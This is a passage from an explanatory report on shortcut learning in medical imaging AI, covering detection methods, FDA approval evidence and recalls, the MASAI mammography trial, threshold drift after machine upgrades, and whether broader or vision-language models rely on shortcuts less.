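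But some of these changes may have been correct. The editing tool often enlarged the heart when the request was for a different finding. This happened in 35% to 50% of films for most findings and in 92% for fluid in the lungs. A model that then gave a higher score for an enlarged heart was right. The researchers also acknowledge that the tool may make changes people cannot see. This approach can reveal an unexpected link between diseases, but it won't reveal that a model uses scanner noise unless someone thinks to edit the noise.

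### Which methods need a named suspect?

Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues reviewed 173 papers, analysed 37 of them closely, and sorted shortcut detection methods into those based on the model, the data, or measures of uncertainty and bias. Sorting methods by what the user must already know is more useful for finding an unsuspected shortcut. *Mask of Truth* notes that detection methods often look for a single type of bias and need it to be known or labelled beforehand. This is also true of most of the methods above.

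| Method | What the user must supply | Can it find an unsuspected shortcut? |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | A film that contains the shortcut | Sometimes, if the shortcut is compact and visible |
| Concept test | Example pictures of the shortcut | No |
| Influential training images | A film that contains the shortcut | Only by luck |
| Layer probes | Disease labels and a clean network for comparison | It can raise an alarm but not identify the cause |
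| OSCAR | A record of the suspected characteristic for every patient | No |
| Edited films | A description of the change to make | Only links between that change and the model's other scores |

Sparse autoencoders come closer to a way of searching for shortcuts without first guessing what they are. A network's internal features are hard to interpret partly because each one tends to respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to convert these features into a list in which only a few entries are active for any image, and to reconstruct the original features from that list. People or a language model can then look at the images that activate each entry and name it.

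Two recent projects suggest that sparse autoencoders work on medical images. *MedSAE* (Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues, 2025) applied them to MedCLIP and found the new features easier to interpret than the originals. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) used 909,873 CT and MRI images. Just ten of the new features recovered up to 87.8% of the original network's performance on later tasks, and the full set reproduced up to 94% of the variation in the original features. The remaining 6% or more could include a faint trace of the scanner.

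*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) automated the search for shortcuts. It used a sparse autoencoder to identify misleading features in a model trained on CheXpert films with a built-in confounder. Discouraging the model from relying on those features raised its accuracy as high as it could go in the group where it had performed worst, which is good evidence that the search had found the right features. But measuring accuracy by group required labels for the confounder, which a developer facing an unknown shortcut would not have.

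A person or program also has to recognise that a feature is misleading. As with Rudin's readable models, this is easier for a chest drain than for scanner noise, unless the hospital recorded which machine took each image.

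## How well are approved and deployed products checked?

Regulatory approval doesn't rule out a shortcut. The melanoma classifier that gave false alarms on inked moles was already an approved medical device in Europe. Nearly all the models described so far came from research groups, though, and few ever influenced a patient's care. Roberts and colleagues judged none of the COVID-19 models they reviewed fit for clinical use, so doctors had little reason to use them. A manufacturer could argue, with some justification, that no regulator would have approved a pneumonia detector that worked by recognizing hospitals. How much protection approval gives depends on the evidence regulators ask for and on what happens after hospitals start using a product.

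### How a product reaches patients

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a device for a stated intended use, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. Mesko (2026) reports in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* that the FDA has authorized about 1,600 AI devices, with more in radiology than in any other specialty.

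Of the 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024, 877 (97%) came through a route called 510(k). Under 510(k), the maker has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already legally on the market, meaning that the two have a similar purpose and similar technology. This does not always require a clinical test (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*). A product with no suitable predecessor has to go through a stricter review.

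Comparing a new device with an earlier one is a weak defense against shortcuts. Suppose two pneumothorax detectors both rely on chest drains, and their makers test them on similar hospital films. The new one will look equivalent to the old one because both use the same shortcut, and the comparison gives no reason to test them on patients without drains. According to Windecker and colleagues, a maker may even compare its product with one that another company has voluntarily recalled.

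On April 1, 2026, the FDA refused to waive 510(k) review for several kinds of imaging software, which gives some idea of how strict its review is. The radiology AI company Harrison.ai had requested the waiver in October 2025 for makers that already had a clearance, on certain conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices* lists variable performance, false results and the limits of monitoring after release among the agency's reasons.

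Carey, in *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, reports from the agency's reply that over several years the FDA had put every application in one category of computer-aided detection software on hold. In each case, the reasons included faults in the maker's performance testing or results. Many of these makers already had a product on the market. So the review does find problems, including inadequate tests from experienced companies.

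The FDA also argued that experience with one task may not carry over to another. The data, the expertise and the method of establishing the right answer can change with the disease. Even software that finds suspicious spots needs different tests from software that scores a spot the user has chosen. So a narrow task makes a product easier to review, but each new task needs its own evidence. The rules may be one reason products are narrow. AuntMinnie's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* reports a complaint in the petition that makers often seek US clearance only for narrowly defined diagnostic tasks.

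Another argument in the petition was that radiologists would readily notice if a change made a product less safe or effective. The FDA disagreed, because the true diagnosis is often unknown when the software gives its answer. A doctor who sees a suspicious mammogram may need a biopsy to find out whether the software was right.

For updates, the FDA pointed makers to predetermined change control plans, in which a maker describes the changes it expects to make to its model and how it will test them. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Rules for devices that use generative AI are less settled, and FDA (2026) asked for comments in August on how to evaluate these devices before sale and monitor them afterwards.

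In the European Union, the maker also states an intended purpose and has to back it with a clinical evaluation. Before diagnostic software can carry the CE mark, it generally needs an assessment by a notified body, an outside organization that a national authority has designated. Makers must monitor their products after release and issue safety notices when they correct a problem. But the EU has no dedicated public list of AI devices, as Windecker and colleagues point out, so outsiders can't easily count the products on the European market or compare the evidence for them. Most of what researchers know about authorized products therefore comes from American records.

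### What evidence the products had

The FDA publishes a summary for each device it authorizes. In *Toward Stronger FDA Approval Standards for AI Medical Devices*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe their study of the summaries for all 130 AI devices authorized between January 2015 and December 2020. Makers had tested 126 of them only retrospectively, on data collected before anyone used the device. None of the 54 high-risk devices had a prospective study, which tests a device as people use it.

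Only 37 summaries (28%) reported tests at more than one site, and eight of those reported exactly two. Summaries for 17 devices (13%) gave results for demographic subgroups. Summaries for 59 devices gave no sample size, and the median among the rest was 300. If one chest X-ray in a hundred shows a collapsed lung without a drain, as in the earlier example, 300 ordinary chest X-rays would include only about three, so a maker would have to seek out such patients to learn anything about them.

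Wu and colleagues also trained three pneumothorax models, each on chest X-rays from a different American hospital, and tested each model on X-rays from all three. The models were substantially less accurate on X-rays from hospitals where they hadn't been trained. On the Boston hospital's X-rays, the AUC gap between white and Black patients was 0.024 for the model trained there, and 0.043 and 0.109 for the other two. Wu and colleagues attribute the variation to differences between the hospitals' patients, though chest drains or labeling rules could have contributed. These were research models, so the experiment shows why testing at several hospitals matters, but not that any authorized product fails.

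Later devices have a somewhat better record. Windecker and colleagues found a clinical performance study for 505 of the 903 devices (56%). According to the documents, the makers of 218 devices had done no such study. The documents for the other 180 had no information either way.

| Among the 505 devices with a clinical study | Devices |
|---|---|
| Randomized trial | 12 |
| Prospective study without randomization | 41 |
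| Retrospective study | 193 |
| Design not stated | 259 |
| Information on sex subgroups | 145 |
| Information on age subgroups | 117 |

Of all 903 devices, 6% had a prospective study of either kind, compared with 3% in the earlier count. In its comments on the Harrison.ai petition, RSNA, the main North American society of radiologists, still described prospective trials as relatively lacking.

These figures cover only public documents. The FDA also sees confidential files, so a maker may have tested its product at a second hospital even if the public summary doesn't mention one. But a hospital choosing a product has only the public record and whatever the maker tells it. Even a full set of results by age and sex would not have revealed the reliance on chest drains.

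### What recalls reveal

Makers have recalled few authorized products, either to correct them or to take them off the market, though one might expect many recalls if the products had serious faults. Windecker and colleagues counted 43 recalled devices among the 903, or 4.8%. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found that 60 (6.3%) had been recalled at least once, for a total of 182 recalls. Of these, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general.

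Researchers disagree about whether clinical testing before release prevents recalls. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported validation, after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and clearance period. They suggest the FDA could issue temporary clearances that lapse unless the maker supplies confirming data.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found a similar raw difference. Makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. They had also recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a physical device, against 2.1% of software-only products. After adjusting for hardware and other factors, Ren and colleagues estimated that the risk of a recall in the first year, for a typical device with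 no reported safety problems, was 4.9% without a clinical study and 3.7% with one. The margins of error overlapped almost completely. Hardware, which Lee and colleagues did not adjust for, may therefore explain part of the effect they found.

Neither analysis identifies a recall caused by a shortcut, but one would be hard to recognize from the records. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices was a mismatch between how people used the product and how the maker expected them to use it, followed by software faults and unexpected output. A shortcut could be recorded under any of these categories. It could also cause no recall, because someone has to notice a pattern in the errors first. A doctor who finds a collapsed lung that the software missed will usually treat the patient and move on. A radiologist had to read through many of the cases the CheXNet copy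 missed to see that they tended to lack drains. A low recall rate is therefore weak evidence that products are free of shortcuts.

### The Swedish screening trial

Some products have much better evidence than a retrospective test. The strongest comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support between April 2021 and December 2022. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published its main result in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*.

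In the group without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is the usual practice in Sweden. In the other group, a commercial model called Transpara gave each exam a score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the exams that scored 10, and one read the rest. The radiologists could see the score, and on exams that scored 8 or more the software also marked suspicious spots. Lund University, which ran the trial, describes the model's two jobs as triage and detection support. The model never decided alone whether to call a woman back for more tests.

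The trial measured success mainly by interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if there is no next one. They are a good check on any screening method because doctors find them whether or not the software flagged anything.

| | With AI support | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers caught at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
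| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher, so chance could easily explain the difference. The researchers set out to show only that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI, and they did. The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031).

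Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, counting both those found at screening and interval cancers, that were found at screening. The published rates imply about 340 cancers found at screening and 82 interval cancers in the AI group, and about 260 and 93 in the other group. With 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%, so most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers. Finding a cancer early can save a life, but screening also finds some cancers that would never have caused harm. Sensitivity improved for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to the milk ducts, which makes it less likely that the extra cancers were mostly harmless.

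None of this required knowing how Transpara reaches its scores. Because women were randomly assigned to get AI support or not, the two groups should have had nearly the same mix of ages and cancers, and any harm from a shortcut would have worsened the AI group's results. This is the kind of evidence Alex John London had in mind when he compared diagnostic models with aspirin. It is also the best support in medical imaging for one part of the scope claim, that testing can establish how an opaque model behaves.

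The trial verified a screening process that combined the model with radiologists, though, not the model alone. At least one radiologist read every mammogram and could still catch a cancer that the model scored too low. The result doesn't establish that the model could replace that radiologist.

The trial also covered only one setting. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* quotes an outside expert who points out that it took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and radiologists of moderate to high experience. If Transpara's scores depended on some trace that this type of machine leaves in its images, the trial could not have revealed it, because every woman was scanned on the same type of machine.

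The improvement held across age groups and levels of breast density. Sensitivity for women with extremely dense breasts, whose tumors are hard to see on a mammogram, was 71.1% with AI and 60% without (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026). That is reassuring about a known difficulty, but the subgroup results call for similar caution because the trial could check only the groups its researchers had thought to define.

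Few other products could be tested in a trial this large and long. Even with more than 50,000 women in each group, the trial had too few interval cancers to distinguish a 12% fall from chance. The main result came out almost five years after the first woman enrolled, and a maker could have updated its software several times by then.

### When the imaging equipment changes

The clearest published case of a change in equipment affecting a commercial model comes from the breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland. Researchers ran Mia, a CE-marked mammography model, on 55,916 past exams to see what it would have recommended. The maker had trained it on images from several brands of machine but had not evaluated it on the type used in Grampian. At the maker's standard threshold, Mia would have called back 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% the service had called back.

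The maker then used some of the Grampian exams to calculate a higher threshold. With that threshold, Mia's callback rate jumped on four of the five machines, each on a different date. The dates matched an upgrade of the machines' own software, and nobody had changed Mia. Each month, Mia would have called back between 8% and 13% of women before the upgrade and between 24% and 39% afterwards. The first human reader's rate stayed below 10% throughout.

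Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026) report in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* that the upgrade changed the sharpness of the images in a way people could hardly see. They put the jump at about fourfold, though the monthly figures suggest nearer threefold. Setting a separate threshold for each version of the machine software was a simple remedy once the cause was known. With it, Mia would have called back 13% of women and caught 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening, compared with 261 caught by the first human reader.

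In the Grampian results, Mia's scores went up when the images changed, but this doesn't show that it relied on a shortcut. The scores would rise if the model used sharpness as a sign of cancer, but also if it detected real signs, such as tiny calcium deposits, and sharper images made harmless specks look more like them. Mia still ranked women well, with an overall AUC of 0.95. To find a shortcut, someone would have to test the product specifically for one, as Seah and colleagues did with a commercial chest X-ray model.

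The distinction may matter less to women in a screening program than to a researcher, because a sound model with the wrong threshold can still send thousands of healthy people for unnecessary tests. A new threshold can fix that, but it can't make a model that relies on chest drains detect collapsed lungs in patients without a drain.

Differences between machines are common, even within British breast screening. Mackenzie and colleagues collected settings from 498 British mammography systems between January 2023 and February 2024. They found seven models of machine, with between two and seven software versions in use for each. Radiation doses on the Siemens machines ranged from 80% to 150% of the standard. One screening unit seemed to have image processing made specially for it. The audit didn't test any AI, so it doesn't show how many of these differences matter.

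### A well-tested model in a new decade

A Google model still needed adjustment after more thorough preparation than the product in Grampian, whose maker hadn't tested it on the right machine. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) first ran the model on past mammograms from 115,973 women at five British screening services, taken on machines from three manufacturers. They followed the women's records for 39 months, so the test included cancers missed at the original screening. The model caught 54.1% of all the cancers, and the first human reader caught 43.7%. They also compared results by age, ethnicity, breast density and neighborhood deprivation, and found no systematic disparities.

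One warning sign was that the model would have called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer type of Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older Hologic type. Only 4,692 women had images from the newer type, and differences between the two groups of women could explain some of the gap.

The researchers then ran the model on 9,266 new exams at 12 sites in London in 2023, without letting its output affect anyone's care. They had chosen its threshold using data from 2016. After about two weeks, they saw that the model was flagging too many women for recall, and they raised the threshold.

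| | Model, first threshold | First reader, same period | Model, new threshold | First reader, same period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10% | 4.7% |

The model's AUC was 0.98 on both the old and the new mammograms when the researchers judged both by cancers found at screening. It still ranked patients as well after seven years, although its calibration had worsened. Again, the study found no shortcut. But a hospital that had relied on the retrospective test, which was better than most products get, would have called back about twice as many women as expected.

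Updates to the AI can have effects of a similar size. In a Norwegian comparison, *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one version of a commercial mammography product gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and another to 93.5%. Even an improvement like this would change which patients get a second reading at a hospital that sends only top-scoring exams to two radiologists. The evidence from a trial such as MASAI applies to the version its researchers tested.

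### What monitoring can notice

A change control plan covers changes the maker intends to make to its own model. In Grampian, another company's machines changed while the model stayed the same, so only someone monitoring the model's output at the hospital could have caught the problem. Kelly and colleagues did catch their problem that way, but they warn that results varied so much from week to week that gradual changes would be hard to spot.

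A rise in a model's callback rate is much easier to notice than a rise in the cancers it misses. Suppose a service screens 1,000 women a month and finds eight cancers among them. If the model's callback rate doubles from 6% to 12%, it will flag about 60 extra women in the first month, when chance would rarely account for more than 15. If the model instead goes from catching 90% of the cancers to catching 80%, it will miss less than one extra cancer a month, and the service would need most of a year to have a good chance of noticing. Even then, it would notice only if its radiologists found the cancers that the model missed. Cancers that both missed would be found later, when a woman developed symptoms or came back for her next screening.

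Monitoring of this kind is also designed to detect changes in performance, so it can miss a shortcut that was present from the start. A pneumothorax detector that relies on chest drains would have done so since the hospital installed it, and its monthly figures could look steady.

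## Do broader models rely on shortcuts less?

Most of the models that relied on chest drains, surgical ink or signs of which hospital an image came from were narrow. This is evidence against narrow tasks only if broader models rely on shortcuts less. If a narrow task makes a model easier to check, a broader model should be harder to check on the same disease and surprise its developers more often.

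A model can be broad in its labels, its training data or its uses. A chest X-ray product that reports 124 findings has broad labels, but hospitals use it only on chest X-rays. Training data are broad if they come from many hospitals or cover many kinds of image. General vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in words, are broad in use. Large models are often broad in all of these ways, which makes it hard to tell what caused a difference in behavior.

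### A product with 124 labels

The best result for a broad model comes from Annalise CXR, a commercial product trained to detect 124 findings on chest X-rays. Seah and colleagues tested how well it detected pneumothorax in 2,557 X-ray studies from Australia and the United States. Three chest radiologists labeled each study and could consult the patient's earlier and later scans. The researchers treated a fall in AUC of more than 0.05 as clinically significant.

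They separated simple pneumothorax from tension pneumothorax, in which trapped air pushes the center of the chest to one side.

| Patients in the test | AUC, simple | AUC, tension |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.981 | 0.997 |
| No chest drain | 0.986 | 0.998 |
| No air under the skin | 0.983 | 0.998 |
| No fractures | 0.979 | 0.997 |
| Not upright | 0.968 | 0.995 |

Performance was no worse in any subgroup than overall, by the margin the researchers used. The result for patients without drains is striking because the CheXNet copy had an AUC of only 0.77 on untreated cases.

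Drains would have been a useful clue in this test too. They appeared in 101 of the 166 studies with simple pneumothorax and 179 of the other 2,391. Checking only for a drain would give an AUC of 0.77, by the formula used earlier for hospitals. That clue can't distinguish between patients without drains, so the product's AUC of 0.986 in that group is good evidence that it recognizes the collapsed lung itself.

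It is weaker evidence that the product ignores drains, because the study, like the MedCLIP probes, gives no AUC for distinguishing patients with an untreated pneumothorax from patients with a drain and no pneumothorax, although the test set contained both.

### Would extra labels weaken a shortcut?

Seah and colleagues think the labels explain the result. The 124 findings included drains, fractures and air under the skin, so the network had to learn these as separate findings. The patient's position was not one of the findings, and the AUC for simple pneumothorax fell most in patients who were not upright. Seah and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. The fall was only 0.013 and could be due to chance, and a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

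It is not obvious that a drain label would remove the shortcut. A network with several labels usually adds up a penalty for each:

L = L_pneumothorax + L_drain + …

Suppose the pneumothorax score is

w₁ × air + w₂ × drain

where "air" and "drain" are features the network has learned. The drain label encourages the network to learn a good drain feature, but L_drain doesn't depend on w₂, so it never penalizes the pneumothorax score for using that feature. If the network detects the air perfectly, the drain adds nothing and w₂ can be zero. If it misses small pockets of air, the drain still helps to predict those cases, and a positive w₂ lowers the penalty.

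So a drain label helps mainly if it leads the network to learn a better air feature, for example by discouraging a single feature that responds to both air and drains. More accurate pneumothorax labels could have the same effect. This is consistent with Seah and colleagues' suspicion that a model may rely more on such cues for findings it detects less well.

Extra labels can also introduce shortcuts. *Improving Multi-Task Generalization via Regularizing Spurious Correlation* (2022), a study from outside medicine, found that models trained on several tasks at once were more prone than single-task models to use misleading knowledge from the other tasks. A chest X-ray model might learn that one disease predicts another because the two often occurred together in the hospitals that supplied its training data.

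The Annalise study can't show whether breadth made the model less reliant on shortcuts, because it didn't include a narrower model trained on the same films. The product's performance could be due to better labels or more training data than the public collections offer. It also received X-rays at full resolution, often with more than one view of the patient. The test was retrospective and drew on the same population as the training data. Nine of the eleven authors worked for the maker or were seconded to it, and the maker funded the study. One of the other two was Luke Oakden-Rayner, who had labeled the drains in the study that exposed the problem.

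### More varied training data

The 108 comparisons by Compton and colleagues are a cleaner experiment on the variety of training data. Adding a second hospital's films lowered accuracy for the worst-served group of patients in 47 of them (44%). But a second hospital also brings more films, which should help. When the researchers cut the combined set to the size of the original, accuracy for that group fell in 51% of comparisons.

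Unlike with pneumonia, a second hospital almost always helped with enlarged hearts, which were easier to detect.

The content of the training data matters as well as the number of sources. Developers often start with a network already trained on other images, which is called pretraining. In *Source Matters*, Juodelyte, Lu and colleagues (2024) compared networks of the same design pretrained on either ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, or RadImageNet, which contains CT, MRI and ultrasound images. They then trained both on the same medical task, with an artificial shortcut added to the diseased images. In the test, the shortcut appeared only on healthy images.

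The ImageNet and RadImageNet networks did about equally well on ordinary test images. When the shortcut was a small printed tag, reversing it in CT scans cut the AUC of the ImageNet networks from 0.84 to 0.02 and that of the RadImageNet networks to 0.22. When the shortcut was a slight smoothing that people could not see, the AUC fell from 0.70 to 0.01 for the ImageNet networks and from 0.83 to 0.60 for the RadImageNet networks. Juodelyte and colleagues suggest that letters help networks recognize objects in everyday photographs, such as keyboards, and that the networks still rely on letters in medical images.

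The advantage of medical pretraining was smaller when the shortcut was the patient's sex, and it disappeared when the shortcut was noise added to chest X-rays, perhaps because RadImageNet contains no X-rays. This experiment tests the relevance of the pretraining data more than its breadth. But a developer who chose the broader-sounding collection of everyday photographs would usually have got the more fragile model, and would not have found that out from the ordinary test.

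*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2022) compared a more conventional network with a foundation model trained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays from India and the United States. The researchers trained disease classifiers on the foundation model's features using X-rays from CheXpert, and trained the conventional network on the same X-rays. They tested whether the features that mainly separated sick from healthy patients also differed by sex or race. These features differed in 10 of 12 comparisons for the foundation model and 4 of 12 for the conventional network.

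The classifiers built on the foundation model also performed worse overall, and their performance varied more between groups. In detecting fluid around the lungs, they did about 11% worse on Black patients than their average. But the foundation model was available only as a service that returned features, so the researchers could not adjust those features to the new task, whereas they could adjust every layer of the conventional network. That difference might explain much of the result.

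### Hospital signatures in pathology models

Pathology is the best field for studying how very large training sets affect hospital traces, because many groups have released foundation models for tissue slides. In *Do Histopathological Foundation Models Eliminate Batch Effects?*, Kömen, Dippel and colleagues (2024) tested nine such models, trained on about 6,000 to 1.5 million slides. Simple probes could identify the hospital from every model's features, with over 90% accuracy for most models on lung cancer slides from five sources.

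The researchers then trained simple classifiers on these features to tell tumor from normal tissue in slides from two Dutch hospitals. When tumor was equally common at both hospitals, accuracy was above 90%. When all the tumor images in training came from one hospital and all the normal images from the other, and the test images had the reverse arrangement, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

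Newer models, trained on more data, tended to carry stronger hospital signatures, but they were slightly more robust when hospital and tumor were only partly linked. This could be because more data also improve the tumor features, and a classifier with good tumor features gains less from identifying the hospital. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) cites a later comparison of 20 models, also led by Kömen, in which those trained on more data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.692). The models also differ in size and training method, so the amount of data may not be the cause.

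de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, looked at which images a model treats as similar. For each image they found the 50 others with the closest features, then divided the number that shared its cancer type by the number that shared its hospital. Only one of ten models, Virchow2, had a ratio above 1. The mistakes also followed the hospital. When a classifier built on another model, Phikon-v2, chose the wrong cancer type, the closest image responsible came from the same hospital more than 95% of the time, against 20% expected by chance.

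A more recent measure gives every image its own score. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, define it as

margin = (d_hospital − d_tissue) / (d_hospital + d_tissue)

Here d_tissue is the average distance to the five nearest images of the same tissue type from other hospitals, and d_hospital is the average distance to the five nearest images of a different tissue type from the same hospital. If d_tissue is 0.2 and d_hospital is 0.3, the margin is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, which means the tissue matters more. A negative margin means the hospital matters more.

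On lymph node images, the typical margin of 20 pathology models ranged from −0.44 to 0.20, and it was positive for 13 of them. But for every model, the average margin on the worst tenth of images was negative. A model trained on everyday photographs had a higher typical margin than 11 of the 20, although it was worse than all of them at recognizing tumors. When Grisi and colleagues trained classifiers on data that linked tissue type to hospital, the models with higher margins lost less accuracy. A developer can therefore use margins to compare models before building on them, but only for hospitals or other confounders that someone has recorded.

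One study did remove most of the hospital signature, using a general model. In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to describe only the biological features of groups of tissue images, leaving out color and brightness. A second program turned the descriptions into numerical features. From these, a probe could identify which of two hospitals an image came from 62% of the time, compared with more than 99% for the pathology models. Classifiers built on these features also kept nearly all their accuracy when the link between hospital and tumor was reversed.

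General training alone doesn't explain this. The image networks inside two other general models, Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-3.2, revealed the hospital more than 99% of the time on the same images. When Zhang and colleagues told Gemini to describe the staining as well, the hospital became much easier to predict. The improvement came from using a broad model narrowly, to write a description that left little room for traces of the hospital. This resembles Drexler's limit on information, but here the limit depends on the model following its instructions.

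### Image-and-text models and drains

Models trained on X-rays and their reports have broader uses than a pneumothorax detector, because a user can check an X-ray for any finding they can describe in a phrase. Sourget and colleagues tested six of these models. Each converts images and phrases into lists of numbers, and is trained so that an X-ray and a matching description get similar lists. The researchers tested for pneumothorax, without further training, by measuring whether an X-ray's list was closer to the list for "Chest Pneumothorax" or the one for "Chest No Findings".

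Five of the six models did better on pneumothorax films with drains than on those without. The gaps ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The exception, CXR-CLIP, was no better than guessing at pneumothorax on another collection. Radiology reports often mention drains, so these models probably had something like a drain label in training, but the gap remained.

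Small untreated pneumothoraces could explain part of the difference, as in the earlier drain studies. The size of the gap also seems to depend on how researchers get predictions from the model, since Pedersen and colleagues found an AUC gap of only 0.028 when they trained probes on MedCLIP, one of the six models.

### Answering from the question

Vision-language models can answer from the wording of the question, a shortcut that image classifiers can't take. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, tested for this with 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. One model that received only the text was right 55.3% of the time, more often than two models that also received the X-ray. On a set of questions where the finding was always present, it scored 91.8%, because it usually said yes.

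The researchers then kept each question and swapped the X-ray for another patient's. A model that was right before should change its answer only if the new patient differs on the finding in question. The comparison included simple classifiers, one per finding, built on the features of an image network.

| System | Correct answers changed when the finding differed | Correct answers changed when it was the same |
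|---|---|---|
| One classifier per finding | 59.5% | 17.7% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 53.5% | 23.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 48.4% | 25.7% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 15.0% | 13.6% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 0% | 0% |

LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes every time. The narrow classifiers followed the image most closely, but they had an advantage because their developers had trained them on exactly these findings. None of the systems performed well. On 200 balanced cases, they scored between 50% and 73%, while two radiologists scored 86% and 82%.

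The narrow classifiers were worse than Gemma at handling irrelevant images. When the researchers replaced the X-ray with a photograph of a cat, the classifiers reported the finding 84% of the time. Gemma declined to answer 1,599 of 1,852 such questions (86%), usually replying that there was no chest in the picture. A classifier that can return only a score cannot indicate that an image is unsuitable, so someone has to check its inputs.

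Other evaluations suggest that reliance on text is common. *PathoJev* (2026) describes two versions of a pathology model that scored 94.6% and 95.1% on the same questions. Without the images, the smaller version fell to 62.1%, but the larger one still scored 86.2%. The larger version may well use the image when it has one, but its score on those questions is poor evidence that it does. In *SurgCheck* (2026), a study of questions about surgical images, a model did much worse on questions about actions and their targets once the researchers removed verbal clues from the wording, even though it still had the image. Questions about spatial relations were harder to answer from the wording.

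Hospitals would often give such a model the patient's history too. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) paired X-rays with the histories of patients who had the opposite diagnosis. Misleading text did far more damage than a misleading image in every model tested, including proprietary ones. *ModaLens* (2026) found that adding the X-ray to a radiology report lowered a model's balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) from 0.770 to 0.717. But the labels used to score it came from the reports, so the X-ray may have made the model disagree with the report without making its answers wrong.

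These results support one part of the scope claim. A leading question or another patient's history can't affect a pneumonia detector that receives only pixels, and its developers know this without testing.

### What the comparisons hold fixed

| Comparison | What differed | What stayed the same |
|---|---|---|
| Compton and colleagues, equal-sized training sets | Films from one hospital or two | Labels, use, network design, test patients |
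| Juodelyte and colleagues | Kind of images in pretraining | Labels, use, network design |
| Glocker and colleagues | Pretraining data and method, and whether the features could adapt | Labels, use, final training films |
| Pathology foundation models | Training data, size and method | Labels and use in the test |
| Lotfinia and colleagues | Training data, range of uses, training on the specific findings | Findings and X-rays in the test |
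| Seah and colleagues | No narrower model to compare | Not applicable |

None of these medical studies varied only the number of labels or only the range of uses. Compton and colleagues did isolate the variety of training data, but they only compared training on data from one hospital with training on data from two. Adding the second hospital's data made results worse about as often as it improved them.

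The missing experiment on labels would be simple to design. A developer would train the same network twice on the same films, once with only the pneumothorax labels and once with labels for every finding, including drains. The developer would then test both versions on patients with an untreated pneumothorax and patients with a drain but no pneumothorax. If the version trained with more labels was better at ranking the first group as more likely to have a pneumothorax, a narrow label set would be part of the cause of the drain shortcut. The maker of a product like Annalise CXR already has the necessary labels.

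## Can a known shortcut be removed?

A developer who knows that a pneumothorax model relies on chest drains can often greatly reduce that reliance, and a narrow task makes the result easier to check. The model gives one score for one disease, so a single yes-or-no shortcut divides patients into only four groups: with or without a collapsed lung, and with or without a drain. If the repair has worked, the model should do about as well on patients who have only one of the two as on patients who have both or neither. A model that answers any question about any image would need a check like this for every question.

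### Four ways to repair a model

The simplest repair is to balance the training data. Suppose a training set has 1,000 films, half of them with pneumothorax. Drains appear on 375 of the 500 pneumothorax films and on 125 of the other 500. The developer uses each film in the two smaller groups three times, so that every group has 375 films. A drain then no longer predicts the diagnosis in the training data, just as the hospital no longer predicted pneumonia when Zech and colleagues made the disease equally common at both hospitals. But the repeated films still come from the same 250 patients, and a network may memorize them.

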